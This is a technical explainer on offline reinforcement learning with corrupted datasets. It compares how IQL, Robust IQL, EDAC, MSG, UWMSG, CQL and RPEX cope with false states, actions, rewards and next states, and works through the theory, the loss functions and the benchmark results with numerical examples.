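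The other problem is the squared error between the policy's action and the recorded one, because recorded actions have more influence the farther they are from the policy's action. Suppose 70% of the recorded torques are good and identical, while the other 30% are off by 1.0 in the same direction and each have a quarter of the weight of a good one. Minimizing the squared error moves the policy's torque about 0.1 away from the good one. Minimizing the absolute error would instead give the weighted median, which is exactly the good torque.

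Corruption-averse advantage-weighted regression (CAWR) replaces IQL's squared policy loss with one that is less sensitive to actions far from the policy's output. It also trains the policy more often on records with high estimated advantages, while Q and V still train on uniformly sampled records.

On Hopper's medium dataset, which a mediocre policy collected, Hu first trained the advantage estimates and then compared policy losses. The squared and Huber losses both scored 59.1, and absolute error scored 61.3. A loss called Flat, whose gradient fades to zero for actions far from the policy's own, scored 76.2. With the squared loss, the six ways of resampling by advantage gave scores from 63.9 to 89.0. Flat reached 96.0 with one of them, but three others reduced its score to between 30 and 52.

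The full algorithm combines absolute error with resampling, and most of its improvement seems to come from resampling. On six Walker2d and HalfCheetah datasets, switching only the loss from squared to absolute error changed each score by at most 3.5 points and slightly lowered the average. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, Hu's version of IQL scored 62.6 and the full algorithm scored 93.3. However, Kostrikov and colleagues had reported 86.7 for IQL on that dataset, so much of the gain may be due to a weak baseline.

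Hu also reports the highest score reached so far in training, rather than the final policy's score. This hides any later decline, and someone with only logged data couldn't use that score to pick the best policy.

These results don't show whether CAWR would help with altered records. Resampling by advantage might even make the damage worse, because adversarial action corruption pairs bad actions with good outcomes. Those actions may then have high estimated advantages, so the algorithm would copy them more often. A loss that is less sensitive to distant actions doesn't have this weakness, because it limits their influence whatever their estimated advantage.

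## Why do ensemble methods fail on corrupted data?

EDAC and MSG have no imitation term to keep the policy close to recorded actions. Instead, they penalize disagreement among several Q functions. This works well against actions that are missing from the data, but corrupted records are part of the data, so training pulls every Q function towards the same false targets and leaves little disagreement to penalize. This is probably a large part of why both methods collapse, although no experiment has isolated the cause.

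### From disagreement to a lower confidence bound

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) develops EDAC from a simpler method called SAC-N. SAC-N trains N Q functions on the same data and uses the lowest of their N estimates to compute both the value target for every Q function and the quantity that the policy maximises.

The minimum acts as a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate some number of standard deviations below the mean. If the estimates are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is about m − kσ. A larger ensemble is more pessimistic because k grows with the number of Q functions. By An and colleagues' formula, k is about 0.6 for 2 Q functions, 1.55 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3 for 500.

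MSG, introduced in *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022), computes its bound directly as the mean minus the standard deviation. Each Q function learns from its own target, r + γQᵢ(s', π(s')), which includes no penalty. The penalty appears only in the objective the policy maximises.

Suppose five Q functions estimate the value of three torques for a Hopper in mid-stride, and the third torque's true value is 280. The numbers are invented.

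| Torque | Five estimates | Mean | Minimum | Mean − SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded accurately | 298, 299, 300, 301, 302 | 300 | 298 | 298.6 |
| Never recorded | 270, 290, 310, 330, 350 | 310 | 270 | 281.7 |
| Recorded with a false next state | 316, 318, 320, 322, 324 | 320 | 316 | 317.2 |

The untried torque has a higher mean score than the accurately recorded one, but both bounds correctly rank the recorded torque higher. The torque with the false next state still scores highest by every measure, because the five Q functions all assign it about the same wrong value.

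An and colleagues found that even on clean data, SAC-N sometimes needed a huge ensemble, with 500 Q functions for Hopper's medium dataset, because the Q functions' slopes had become too similar. If all of them rise in the same direction from a recorded torque, they also give similar values to untried torques in that direction, so SAC-N doesn't penalize those torques. EDAC adds a loss term that makes the slopes differ, which cut the number of Q functions needed to as little as a tenth.

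### Pessimism without an ensemble

CQL gets its pessimism from an extra term in the loss for Q:

α × (average Q of actions the policy favours − average Q of recorded actions)

For a simple table of Q values, setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − (α/2) × (p/d − 1)

where p is the probability that the policy picks the action and d is the action's share of the records for that state. With α = 5, an action that the policy picks half the time but that makes up 10% of the records loses 10 points. An action with the shares reversed gains 2.

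This correction never raises the value when averaged over the policy's own choices. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this kind of argument to show that each new policy is optimised against a lower bound on its value. However, the bound applies to the environment as the log describes it. The correction depends on how often an action appears in the log, so a falsely recorded torque is treated as an action that the data supports.

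On the other hand, CQL's correction doesn't grow when the Q functions disagree. This may be one reason it kept more of its score than EDAC with randomly corrupted rewards and states.

### Is the penalty aimed at the wrong place?

Ensemble methods rely on their Q functions disagreeing more about unrecorded actions than about recorded ones. Training pushes the Q functions toward agreement only at recorded state-action pairs. An and colleagues checked this on HalfCheetah with 10 Q functions and found that, throughout training, the penalty for disagreement was much larger for uniformly random actions than for actions from the policy that had collected the data.

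Their mathematical argument for EDAC goes further and assumes that all the Q functions agree exactly at a recorded action a. At a nearby action, k units away in direction w, the variance of their estimates is then about

k² · wᵀ Var(∇ₐQ) w

where ∇ₐQ is the slope of Q with respect to the action. The variance is zero at the record itself and grows with distance from it. If the record is false, the penalty is therefore smallest exactly where the error is. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a more recent paper, describes the same aim: *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the minimum limits the spread of overestimated values from state-action pairs outside the data.

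Real Q functions don't agree perfectly on corrupted records, though. Yang and colleagues added an ensemble to IQL and found that, within a corrupted dataset, the penalty was larger for altered records than for clean ones. Disagreement therefore carries some information about which records are false, so an inability to detect corruption doesn't fully explain why ensembles fail.

The effect of a lower Q value for a suspicious record depends on the algorithm. In IQL, it reduces the record's weight when the policy imitates the data. In EDAC and MSG, it makes the policy less likely to choose the recorded action, but training still gives the record's false target the same weight as any other when fitting the Q functions. Because one network represents all postures, fitting that target can distort the Q values of accurate records with similar postures.

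A penalty on a corrupted state helps even less, because it discourages actions in a state that the robot never visits at test time.

### Does the policy make the errors worse?

EDAC and MSG train their policies to choose the action with the highest lower bound on its estimated value. If the Q functions all overestimate the same region, the policy moves there. A version of IQL that trains its policy to maximize Q-values comes closest to testing this explanation. It scored close to zero under mixed corruption, but the experiment had no ensemble and no clean-data control.

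EDAC did about as well with randomly corrupted actions as on clean data, using the same policy update as in the tests where it collapsed. Updating the policy to maximize Q therefore doesn't cause a collapse by itself. It seems to do so when the Q functions are no longer roughly right.

### Do errors build up through the targets?

SAC-N and EDAC put the minimum into every target, so the penalty at one step lowers the value at the step before. Suppose a Hopper earns 3 points per step and the ten Q functions disagree by the same σ at every next state. The estimated value then settles at

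(3 − 0.99 × 1.55σ) / (1 − 0.99)

With σ = 0.3, the estimate is about 254, modestly below the true value of 300. With σ = 3, it is about −160. A disagreement of 2 points at every step is enough to cancel the entire value of healthy hopping. If corruption makes the Q functions disagree slightly about everything, the penalty no longer separates good actions from bad ones, and the estimates can end up far from the true values.

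MSG keeps the penalty out of its targets, but if each Q function has its own error that recurs in its own targets, that error also accumulates about a hundredfold. Errors with a standard deviation of 3 points per step then become a disagreement of about 300 points among the Q functions, and the mean minus the standard deviation drops to roughly zero.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found another flaw in shared targets by analysing infinitely wide networks. In these networks, the prediction at each next state is a weighted sum of the targets in the dataset, and some of the weights can be negative. With independent targets, the standard deviation is computed after the errors are summed, so the penalty can never be negative. With shared targets, the standard deviations are computed first and then summed, so a negative weight can turn a penalty into a bonus for uncertainty. The researchers simulated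 1,000 small random problems, discarded those in which the estimates would diverge, and found such a bonus in 221 runs.

A comparison by Ye and colleagues suggests that the choice of target matters on corrupted data too. They tested MSG, EDAC and SAC-N with corrupted rewards or next states, using ten seeds. On Hopper with random errors in the next states, MSG's return was 1,552.7, compared with 5.9 for EDAC and 3.9 for SAC-N. EDAC and SAC-N did about equally badly overall, so EDAC's extra loss term probably didn't cause its failure. However, MSG differs from them in more than its targets. It also scored only 12.4 on Hopper with random next states in Yang and colleagues' tests, while its return in Ye and colleagues' tests corresponds to about 48 on the same scale. The two studies may differ in their data, the amount of corruption or the tuning.

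The clearest experiment on taking the minimum comes from IQL, whose standard code trains two Q functions and uses the lower estimate. Yang and colleagues compared this with a single-Q version on Hopper and Walker2d. The single-Q version did notably worse under most kinds of corruption but better when the next states were corrupted, because taking the minimum then repeatedly lowered the estimated values until they were hugely negative. So a little pessimism in the targets protects against some errors and amplifies others. EDAC takes the minimum over more Q functions, which should make the amplification worse, but Yang and colleagues didn't vary the size of its ensemble.

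Another proposed explanation is that errors accumulate along trajectories during training. The scores of several algorithms fell sharply in later updates, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A better test would be to freeze the targets at some point in training, or stop using the learned policy to compute them, and check whether EDAC's scores still collapse.

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* offers another hypothesis, that corruption creates sharp and unreliable minima in the loss. The paper tests its remedy only on IQL and Robust IQL, so it provides no evidence about ensembles.

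### Giving disputed records less weight

Uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG), which Ye and colleagues introduced, uses the disagreement in a second way. It keeps MSG's lower bound for the policy but also changes how the Q functions learn. Each record's squared error is multiplied by

1 / max(1, standard deviation of the Q functions at (s, a))

A record keeps its full weight when ten Q functions differ on it by half a point, but gets a tenth of that weight when they differ by 10 points. This weighting reduces the influence of suspicious targets, which MSG weights the same as any others, but it doesn't help when the Q functions agree on a false value.

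The method's theory starts from ordinary regression. Suppose the log contains 1,000 records of a common posture and one of a rare posture. An error of 100 points in one record shifts the average for the common posture by 0.1 points, but the estimate for the rare posture by 100. Ye and colleagues therefore give less weight to records with few others like them. In a linear model, a record's uncertainty is one divided by the square root of the effective number of records that point in the same direction.

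This theoretical weight depends only on the state and action. It limits the damage that a false reward or next state can do without identifying which records are false, but it also reduces the influence of rare, accurate records. UWMSG replaces the theoretical uncertainty with the ensemble's standard deviation, which also depends on the targets and so can respond to the errors themselves.

The weights also depend on one another, because lowering one record's weight reduces the effective number of similar records. The theoretical algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and repeatedly recalculates them all until none changes by more than a factor of two. Ye and colleagues prove that this process stops and that the resulting weights are accurate enough for their guarantee.

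In the UWMSG paper's own tests, UWMSG beat MSG in all 12 combinations of robot and corruption, with an average return 104% higher. That average combines robots with very different scales of return, and HalfCheetah alone contributes two-thirds of the total gain in points. UWMSG's average return was about 195% higher on HalfCheetah, 81% on Walker2d and 29% on Hopper.

Yang and colleagues later tested UWMSG on all four components, with normalised scores. These are averages over the three robots (medium-replay data, c = 0.3, ε = 1):

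| Corrupted component | MSG, random | UWMSG, random | MSG, adversarial | UWMSG, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2.1 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Actions | 38.3 | 65.7 | 21.9 | 26.9 |
| Rewards | 20.3 | 55.6 | 26.6 | 40.1 |
| Next states | 7.2 | 9.6 | −0.3 | 4.6 |
| Average | 17.0 | 34.0 | 13.7 | 20.0 |

UWMSG, which adds weighting to MSG, doubles MSG's average score under random corruption, but more than 90% of the gain comes from tests with corrupted actions or rewards. It still fails almost completely when states or next states are corrupted. Under adversarial corruption, more than half of the gain comes from a single test, Walker2d with reversed rewards, where the score rises from 9.6 to 52.9. Even with that test included, UWMSG's average of 20.0 is no better than behaviour cloning's 20.5.

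The large gain with corrupted actions is surprising because Ye and colleagues' theory covers only corruption in rewards and next states. The failure with corrupted states is less surprising, because the theory assumes that the recorded state and action used to calculate a record's weight are accurate.

The theory covers corrupted next states, so the failure on them needs another explanation. Yang and colleagues speculate that the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is unstable. This could happen if errors spread through the targets until the Q functions disagree about nearly every record. All the weights would then fall together, and dividing every weight by the same number does not change the best fit.

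The doubled score is nevertheless the best evidence that MSG fails partly because it fits corrupted records too closely, since only the weights changed and the policy still maximized the same kind of lower bound.

### What does the theory guarantee?

Pessimistic methods have some of the strongest theoretical guarantees for corrupted data. Zhang and colleagues analysed a robust form of least-squares value iteration for linear problems with d known features. The algorithm works backwards from the last of H steps:

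1. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Use a robust regression method, which tolerates a share ε of arbitrary records, in place of ordinary least squares.
2. Subtract a penalty that is larger for features with little data.
3. Clip the result to the range of returns that are possible from that step.
4. Choose the action with the highest value, and use that value in the fit for the step before.

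If the data cover every feature direction well, the algorithm needs neither the penalty nor knowledge of ε, the fraction of the data that is corrupt. The remaining loss is proportional to ε, and more data can't remove it. If the data cover only what a good policy does, the penalty is necessary and must include a term in √ε, so the user has to know ε.

Zhang and colleagues use a choice between two actions to prove that this requirement is unavoidable. Suppose a log has 1,000 records. Action 1 appears in 100 of them and always earned a reward of 1. Action 2 appears in the other 900 and earned 1 half the time. If the log is clean, action 1 is better by half a point on average. But if an attacker could alter 10% of the records, action 1 may always have earned 0, with all 100 of its rewards changed. Both cases produce the same log, so any algorithm that does well on clean data will choose action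 1 in the corrupted case too, and lose half a point on average. An online learner could tell the cases apart by trying action 1 a few more times.

The algorithm also can't avoid the loss proportional to dε mentioned earlier, and the proof shows why d, the number of features, matters. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs with 100 records each. An attacker who can alter 0.5% of the log can change 50 records, which is enough to falsify half the records for one pair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε. At the usual corruption rate of 30%, four features are enough to reach that threshold.

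Ye and colleagues tightened the upper bound for false rewards and next states. With good coverage, the extra loss in their linear case is proportional to dζ/n, where ζ is the total shift in the value targets and n is the number of episodes. This rate matches the lower bound they prove and is better than √ε when corruption is rare. At ε = 0.01, for example, √ε is 0.1, ten times as large as ε.

The algorithm also needs to know the amount of corruption, ζ, which sets how strongly it reduces the weights. In the experiments, this strength was tuned instead. The paper suggests a default that depends only on n, which works in theory as long as ζ grows no faster than √n. If a fixed share of the records is corrupted, ζ grows faster than that.

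Even the theory can be too pessimistic on sparse problems. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) considers problems with more features than records, where only a few of the features matter and nobody knows which. Value iteration picks its actions after computing the values, so its penalty has to be large enough for every state and action at once. Because the relevant features are unknown, the penalty must also cover the worst possible set of them. The paper shows that the penalty can then grow so large that the guarantee becomes useless, even on clean data. This is a failure of the proof and doesn't establish that the algorithm itself would perform badly.

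Their alternative is an actor-critic method that fixes a policy and then looks for the lowest starting value consistent with the data, so it needs to be pessimistic only about that value. With enough data, the loss is on the order of H³√(κsε), where κ measures how well the data cover the best policy. The corresponding bound from Zhang and colleagues has d in place of s, which makes it 100 times as large when there are d = 100,000 features and only s = 10 matter.

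The version with this improved guarantee uses a regression method that is computationally intractable in general. A faster regression method gives a weaker guarantee, in which the dependence on corruption is the fourth root of ε, and searching for the lowest starting value remains computationally hard.

### Why don't the guarantees protect EDAC and MSG?

EDAC and MSG lack most of what the proofs rely on, so their experimental results don't contradict the theorems. Both fit their targets with ordinary squared error, and their penalty has no term for the expected amount of corruption. Zhang and colleagues list a robust version with neural networks as an open problem. UWMSG moves toward such a version, but it replaces the theoretical uncertainty with the spread of ten networks' predictions.

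EDAC and MSG are actor-critic methods, like the algorithm in the sparse result, but their pessimism works differently. They lower the value estimate separately for each state and action, while Tran and colleagues lower only the estimated value of a whole policy at the start of an episode.

Value iteration in the theory also makes only H separate fits, each on its own part of the data, whereas the deep algorithms train the same networks for three million updates on targets that those networks keep changing. It also clips every estimate to the range of possible returns. A Hopper that stays upright earns reward at every step, so clipping would rule out a value estimate of −160. Adding such limits to EDAC would be a simple way to test how much of its collapse comes from runaway targets.

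Finally, when 30% of the records are corrupted, as in these experiments, the worst-case guarantees allow a total loss for all but the smallest linear problems. A total loss still isn't inevitable, because the corruption in the experiments is much milder than the attacks in the proofs. IQL keeps more than half of its score under the same conditions, so the data still contain enough information to learn a reasonable policy.

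## Why do corrupted transitions give value targets with heavy tails?

When a log contains a false next state, the value target includes V's estimate for a posture the robot never reached. Many of these estimates are only slightly wrong, but a few can be wrong by hundreds of points, and a squared loss gives those few most of the influence over the Q function. Yang and colleagues found such extreme targets in IQL and consider them a major reason why it performs so badly when next states are corrupted.

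### How a small shift produces an extreme target

At ε = 1, the noise shifts each dimension of s' by at most one standard deviation, so the extreme values in the targets must come from V.

V can be very steep. For Hopper, a slightly greater tilt can turn a stride worth 300 points into a fall worth almost nothing. V can also assign values that no robot could earn. When only next states are corrupted, V never trains on the false postures, so it could value one of them at −300, although a real Hopper gains points at almost every step.

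Suppose ten similar records all have a true target of 300, but three of them have false next states, whose values under V are 295, 250 and −300. With a reward of 3, the targets for those three records become about 295, 251 and −294. A squared loss fits the mean of all ten targets, which is about 235, even though seven of them are exactly right. The target of −294 accounts for 99% of the squared error around the true value.

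A false reward can't do this much damage in the standard experiments, because its range is fixed at ±30 points.

### Measuring the tails

Yang and colleagues measure heavy tails with kurtosis:

κ = average of (X − mean)⁴ / [average of (X − mean)²]²

Kurtosis (κ) is very sensitive to values far from the mean because it raises deviations to the fourth power. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 99% of errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% from one with a standard deviation of 30, the kurtosis is about 240. That 1% also contributes 90% of the average squared error.

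The researchers trained IQL for three million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, then computed the value target r + γV(s') for 2,048 samples. Corrupted next states sharply raised the targets' kurtosis compared with clean data, while corrupted rewards had little effect on it. Datasets with heavier-tailed targets also generally led to lower returns.

This is good evidence that extreme targets occur, but weaker evidence that they cause V to fail in the first place. By the end of training, V has already learned from false targets, so the heavy tails could partly result from its failure. Applying a V trained on clean data to the corrupted next states would show how much of the kurtosis comes from the false postures alone. HalfCheetah would also be a useful test because falling doesn't end its episodes, so its V probably has fewer steep drops, and IQL does much better there with corrupted next states.

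The exact kurtosis values are also unreliable, because a single extreme target among 2,048 samples could raise κ to as much as 2,046.

Pooling the targets from all states can also hide noise. Random reward corruption adds an error with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points and a kurtosis of about 6, because 70% of the errors are zero and the rest are spread widely. If the true targets vary from posture to posture with a standard deviation of, say, 80 points, this noise barely changes the pooled distribution. But the noise still matters because the Q function has to fit the targets for each posture separately. This may explain why Yang and colleagues found that a loss designed for heavy tails also helped with corrupted rewards.

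### Why the lower of two estimates keeps falling

IQL uses the lower of its two Q estimates to fit V and to weight the recorded actions. This technique, clipped double Q-learning, is meant to prevent overestimation, but with corrupted next states it can make the values collapse.

If the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the lower one is on average 0.56σ below the true value. This shortfall enters the next target through V and accumulates about a hundredfold, as in EDAC. A disagreement of 5.4 points at every step would reduce a healthy Hopper's value to zero.

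With a constant σ, the fall eventually stops. It has no limit if the disagreement grows as the values fall. Discounting shrinks an existing error by 1% per step, so the minimum only has to add slightly more than 1% to outpace it. In this simple model, that happens if the two Q functions disagree by an extra 1.8 points for every 100 points that the values have dropped. (The model ignores expectile regression, which pushes V up a little.)

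Heavy-tailed targets make such growth plausible. The two networks start from different random weights, so they may fit the same extreme target to different degrees. As the values become more extreme, V's estimates for unfamiliar postures probably become more extreme too.

This would explain the hugely negative Q values in Yang and colleagues' Hopper runs, and why a single Q function did better there. A single Q function can still be wrong, but nothing systematically selects its low errors. Taking the minimum helped under most other kinds of corruption, so Robust IQL replaces it with an adjustable quantile of several Q functions instead of dropping it entirely.

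Someone with only logged data could detect this failure. If nearly all the recorded rewards are positive and the average Q value is far below zero, the value function has failed.

### The Huber loss

Another remedy is to limit how strongly each target can pull on the Q function. Yang and colleagues replace IQL's squared Q loss with the Huber loss, a standard tool from robust statistics. If x is the difference between the target and the current estimate, the loss is:

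- x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ
- |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ

The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to δ and linear beyond it, so the size of the gradient grows with the error up to δ and then stays constant. An error of 100 points produces a gradient 100 times as large as an error of 1 point under a squared loss, but an equally large one under the Huber loss with δ = 1.

Suppose five similar records have targets of 10, 11, 9, 10 and −90. The squared loss fits their mean, which is −10 and far from all five targets. To find the Huber estimate m for δ = 1, set the total pull to zero. If m is slightly below 10, the target of 11 pulls upwards with the maximum force of 1, and −90 pulls downwards with the same force. They cancel out, which leaves

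(10 − m) + (9 − m) + (10 − m) = 0

and gives m = 9.67. Here the Huber loss has the same effect as discarding the highest and lowest targets and averaging the rest.

Adding the Huber loss to IQL made it much more robust to corrupted next states. In tests that removed the loss from Robust IQL on Walker2d and Hopper, it mattered more for corrupted rewards and next states than for corrupted states and actions. This fits how the target is computed, since only rewards and next states change its value. A corrupted state or action pairs the target with the wrong input, which the Huber loss can't correct unless the target becomes an outlier among the targets of similar states and actions.

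The benefit of the Huber loss may be specific to corrupted data. Yang and colleagues note that Ceron and Castro found it no better than squared error on MinAtar, a set of simplified video games.

### Does the noise average to zero?

Yang and colleagues also prove a convergence result. They hold V fixed and assume that each target equals the correct one plus noise that averages to zero. The noise may be heavy-tailed, but the average of |noise| raised to the power 1 + ν must be finite for some ν > 0. With N records, the largest error in the fitted Q function is then at most proportional to

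N^(−min(ν/(1 + ν), 1/2))

If the noise has finite variance, ν can be 1, and halving the error takes four times as much data. With ν = 0.5, the variance may be infinite, and halving the error takes eight times as much.

The assumption of zero-mean noise is doubtful for false next states. Random corruption shifts a posture up or down with equal probability, but the resulting errors in V needn't be symmetric. Suppose an upright Hopper is worth 300 points, and a shift in tilt of more than half a standard deviation in either direction lowers V to 100. Half of the false next states have such a shift, so at c = 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99, about 15% of the targets are 198 points too low. None are too high, so the average error is about −30 points, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

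Adversarial corruption violates the assumption by design, because the attacker looks for next states with low estimated values. The assumption as printed is also stricter than the proof needs. It requires the noise to average to zero for each combination of state, action and recorded next state. If the reward is accurate, those three determine the target completely, so the noise would have to be zero every time. The proof only needs the noise to average to zero for each state and action.

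The proof also treats the Q function as a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. In Hopper's continuous data, almost every pair occurs only once, so its Huber estimate equals its single target. Any protection against corrupted targets must come from the network's tendency to give similar postures similar values, which the proof leaves out.

In these experiments, the dataset is finite and the noise is bounded, so the targets are also bounded for a fixed V. The difficulty is therefore not infinite variance, though the variance can still be very large.

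However, the Huber loss can work well even when the noise doesn't average to zero. In the tilt example, the mean target is about 270, while the Huber estimate with δ = 1 is 299.8, almost exactly the true value. A Huber estimate with a small δ is close to the median, which is accurate as long as most targets for similar records are accurate.

This causes errors when outcomes are truly random. If an action really led to a fall 15% of the time, with the same values as in the example, its correct Q value would be 270. The Huber loss would still estimate 299.8, and the policy would treat a risky action as almost safe. Hopper's simulator is deterministic, so this error doesn't arise in the benchmark, but it might with a log of medical treatments. The convergence result avoids the problem by requiring a suitable δ, which generally has to grow with the dataset when the noise is skewed, but the experiments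 use fixed values of 3 or less.

Other methods also limit the influence of outliers. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses the median of means, which splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The spread between groups also gives an estimate of uncertainty. *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL with Both Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Data Corruption* uses a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. Its theory allows any change to a small fraction of the rewards and transitions, so the false records don't need to average out, but 30% is more than a small fraction.

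### Does a small δ make the loss more robust?

Yang and colleagues contradict themselves about δ. In their formula, a smaller δ makes the loss more like absolute error, and therefore more robust. For the five targets above, the estimate is 9.95 at δ = 0.1, close to the median of 10, and −10 at δ = 100, which is the ordinary mean. But when they discuss settings, they write that the loss approaches squared error as δ approaches zero, and that larger values are more robust to heavy tails.

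The paper's formula is the standard Huber loss divided by δ, and dividing by a constant doesn't change the best fit. The documentation for Ray, a machine-learning library, gives the standard form as 0.5x² for small errors and δ(|x| − 0.5δ) for larger ones.

However, the experimental results fit the discussion better. In a test with all four components corrupted, the version with δ = 0.1 performed most like IQL, which uses squared error. The settings chosen for random corruption show a similar pattern:

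| Corrupted component | δ chosen for the three robots |
|---|---|
| States | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Actions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Rewards | 3, 3, 1 |
| Next states | 3, 1, 1 |

If the formula describes the code, the researchers used the loss closest to absolute error for corrupted states, where it helped least, and a loss closer to squared error for next states, where the tails were heaviest. The reverse would make more sense, so the code may switch from the quadratic to the linear part of the loss at a point such as 1/δ instead of δ.

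The README that Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) published with the code gives default values for the corruption rate and scale but no formula for the loss. Anyone reusing a published value of δ should first check the loss function in the training script, RIQL.py. The value recommended for mixed corruption, δ = 1, would mean the same thing even if the code uses 1/δ.

### What happens when training continues online?

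He and colleagues corrupt half of the records that a policy collects when it continues learning online. They argue that corruption makes the policy heavy-tailed too, so it sometimes takes very bad actions.

They computed the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so that a normal distribution scores 0) of the policy's actions from 5,000 samples on Hopper. IQL scored about 0.3 when trained on clean data and higher on corrupted data. Robust IQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's, although the Huber loss in Robust IQL is meant to reduce the effect of heavy tails in the targets.

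He and colleagues suggest that the policy inherits its heavy tails from the targets through weighted imitation. This can't be the whole explanation, because several kinds of corruption gave the policy heavy tails, while the targets had them mainly when next states were corrupted. It's also unclear what the measurement implies about the policy in any single state. In each state, the official version of IQL chooses actions from a normal distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of zero. For such a policy, any excess kurtosis above zero must come from pooling actions across states.

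Their method builds on *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which keeps the offline policy unchanged and adds a second policy that learns online. At each step both policies propose an action, and the algorithm usually picks the one with the higher Q value. Robust Policy Expansion (RPEX) adds a term to each action's weight:

κ × (Q − V) / π(a|s)

Here κ is a constant, not kurtosis, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigned to the action it proposed. The term is negative if the action seems worse than average, and its magnitude is largest for actions the policy rarely chooses. The method limits the ratio to between −10,000 and 100, so it can penalise bad actions heavily but favours good ones only a little.

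The published formula seems to contain an error. The derivation puts the penalty inside an exponential with Q, but the final formula adds it outside. Once outside, the penalty can never exceed 1,000 with the paper's settings, while exp(3Q) passes 1,000 when Q is above 2.3. At a Q-value of 300 in Hopper, the penalty would have no effect. The code probably places the penalty differently or rescales Q.

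The table shows average scores over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, starting from policies trained with Robust IQL:

| Corrupted component | Before online training | Robust IQL continued | Policy expansion | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Actions | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next states | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |

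Continuing with Robust IQL lowered the overall average from 58.4 to 54.9, so online training on corrupted records can undo some of what the policy learned offline. RPEX raised the average to 75.2, compared with 66.6 for ordinary policy expansion. With corrupted states, though, even RPEX did slightly worse than the policy it started from. It still beat ordinary policy expansion there, but that may be partly because He and colleagues also changed the policy loss when states were corrupted.

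RPEX's gain over ordinary policy expansion was smallest when next states were corrupted, which is also when the value targets have the heaviest tails. He et al. attribute the limited improvement to errors in those targets. Each new false next state brings more of these errors into training, and choosing better actions doesn't remove them.

The extra term may matter more when the online records are noisier. On Walker2d, the researchers doubled the scale of the noise in online next states and lowered its rate from 50% to 30%. Ordinary policy expansion then fell from 80 to 37.6, while RPEX ended at 77.8. With accurate online records, both methods improved on the offline policy, reaching 94.8 and 98.9.

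## How much do the robust variants of implicit Q-learning add?

Robust IQL raises IQL's average score by 16 points under random corruption and by 23 under adversarial corruption, and takes about 6% longer to train. About half of the gain comes from tests with corrupted next states. The gain is less reliable when states are corrupted, and it disappears in some later tests. Later methods either modify the training further or repair the data first, and repairing the data seems to help the most.

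Yang and colleagues' Robust IQL changes IQL in three ways. It rescales the states, replaces the squared loss for Q with the Huber loss, and uses a low quantile of several Q functions instead of the lower of two.

### Rescaling the states

Robust IQL subtracts the mean from each state dimension and divides by the standard deviation. It calculates both figures from all the recorded states and next states together, because either may be corrupted.

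In Hopper, corruption at ε = 1 can shift the torso height by up to 0.18 and the angular velocity of the foot joint by up to 5.1. Without rescaling, the largest velocity error the network receives is about 28 times the largest height error, and it can mask the height, which strongly affects whether the robot falls. After rescaling, both errors are at most about 1.

Earlier researchers had found that rescaling makes little difference on clean data. On corrupted data, IQL with rescaling outscored standard IQL in most of Yang and colleagues' tests. Other algorithms could also use rescaling, so this part of the gain isn't specific to Robust IQL.

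The ordinary mean and standard deviation work here because the noise is bounded. If a faulty sensor logged 1% of Hopper's torso heights as 100 metres, the standard deviation would rise to about 10 metres. Rescaling would then shrink the real variation of 0.18 metres to about 0.02, which would have little effect on the network's output.

### A low quantile instead of the minimum

Robust IQL trains K Q functions, sorts their estimates for each recorded action and takes the one at position α(K − 1) + 1, interpolating if the position falls between two estimates. With two Q functions and α = 0, the result is the minimum that IQL uses.

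Suppose five Q functions estimate the values of two torques recorded in nearly the same posture. Their estimates are 299.8, 299.9, 300.0, 300.1 and 300.2 for an accurate record, and 298, 299, 300, 301 and 302 for a corrupted one. Both sets of estimates have a mean of 300. The last column shows how many times as much weight the accurate record gets as the corrupted one when the policy imitates the data, with β = 3.

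| α | Position among the five | Accurate record | Corrupted record | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest | 299.80 | 298.0 | 221 |
| 0.1 | 40% of the way from lowest to second lowest | 299.84 | 298.4 | 75 |
| 0.25 | Second lowest | 299.90 | 299.0 | 15 |
| 0.5 | Median | 300.00 | 300.0 | 1 |

A small disagreement can therefore remove most of a record's influence on the policy, but the penalty works only if the disagreement is large relative to the error. If all five estimates for the corrupted record were 2 points higher, its quantile at α = 0.1 would be 300.4, and it would get about five times as much weight as the accurate record.

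The quantile also lowers V. At α = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, V for this posture would be 299.4 instead of 300. A shortfall of 0.6 points in every target would accumulate to about 60 points. This is a mild form of the collapse that the minimum can cause when next states are false.

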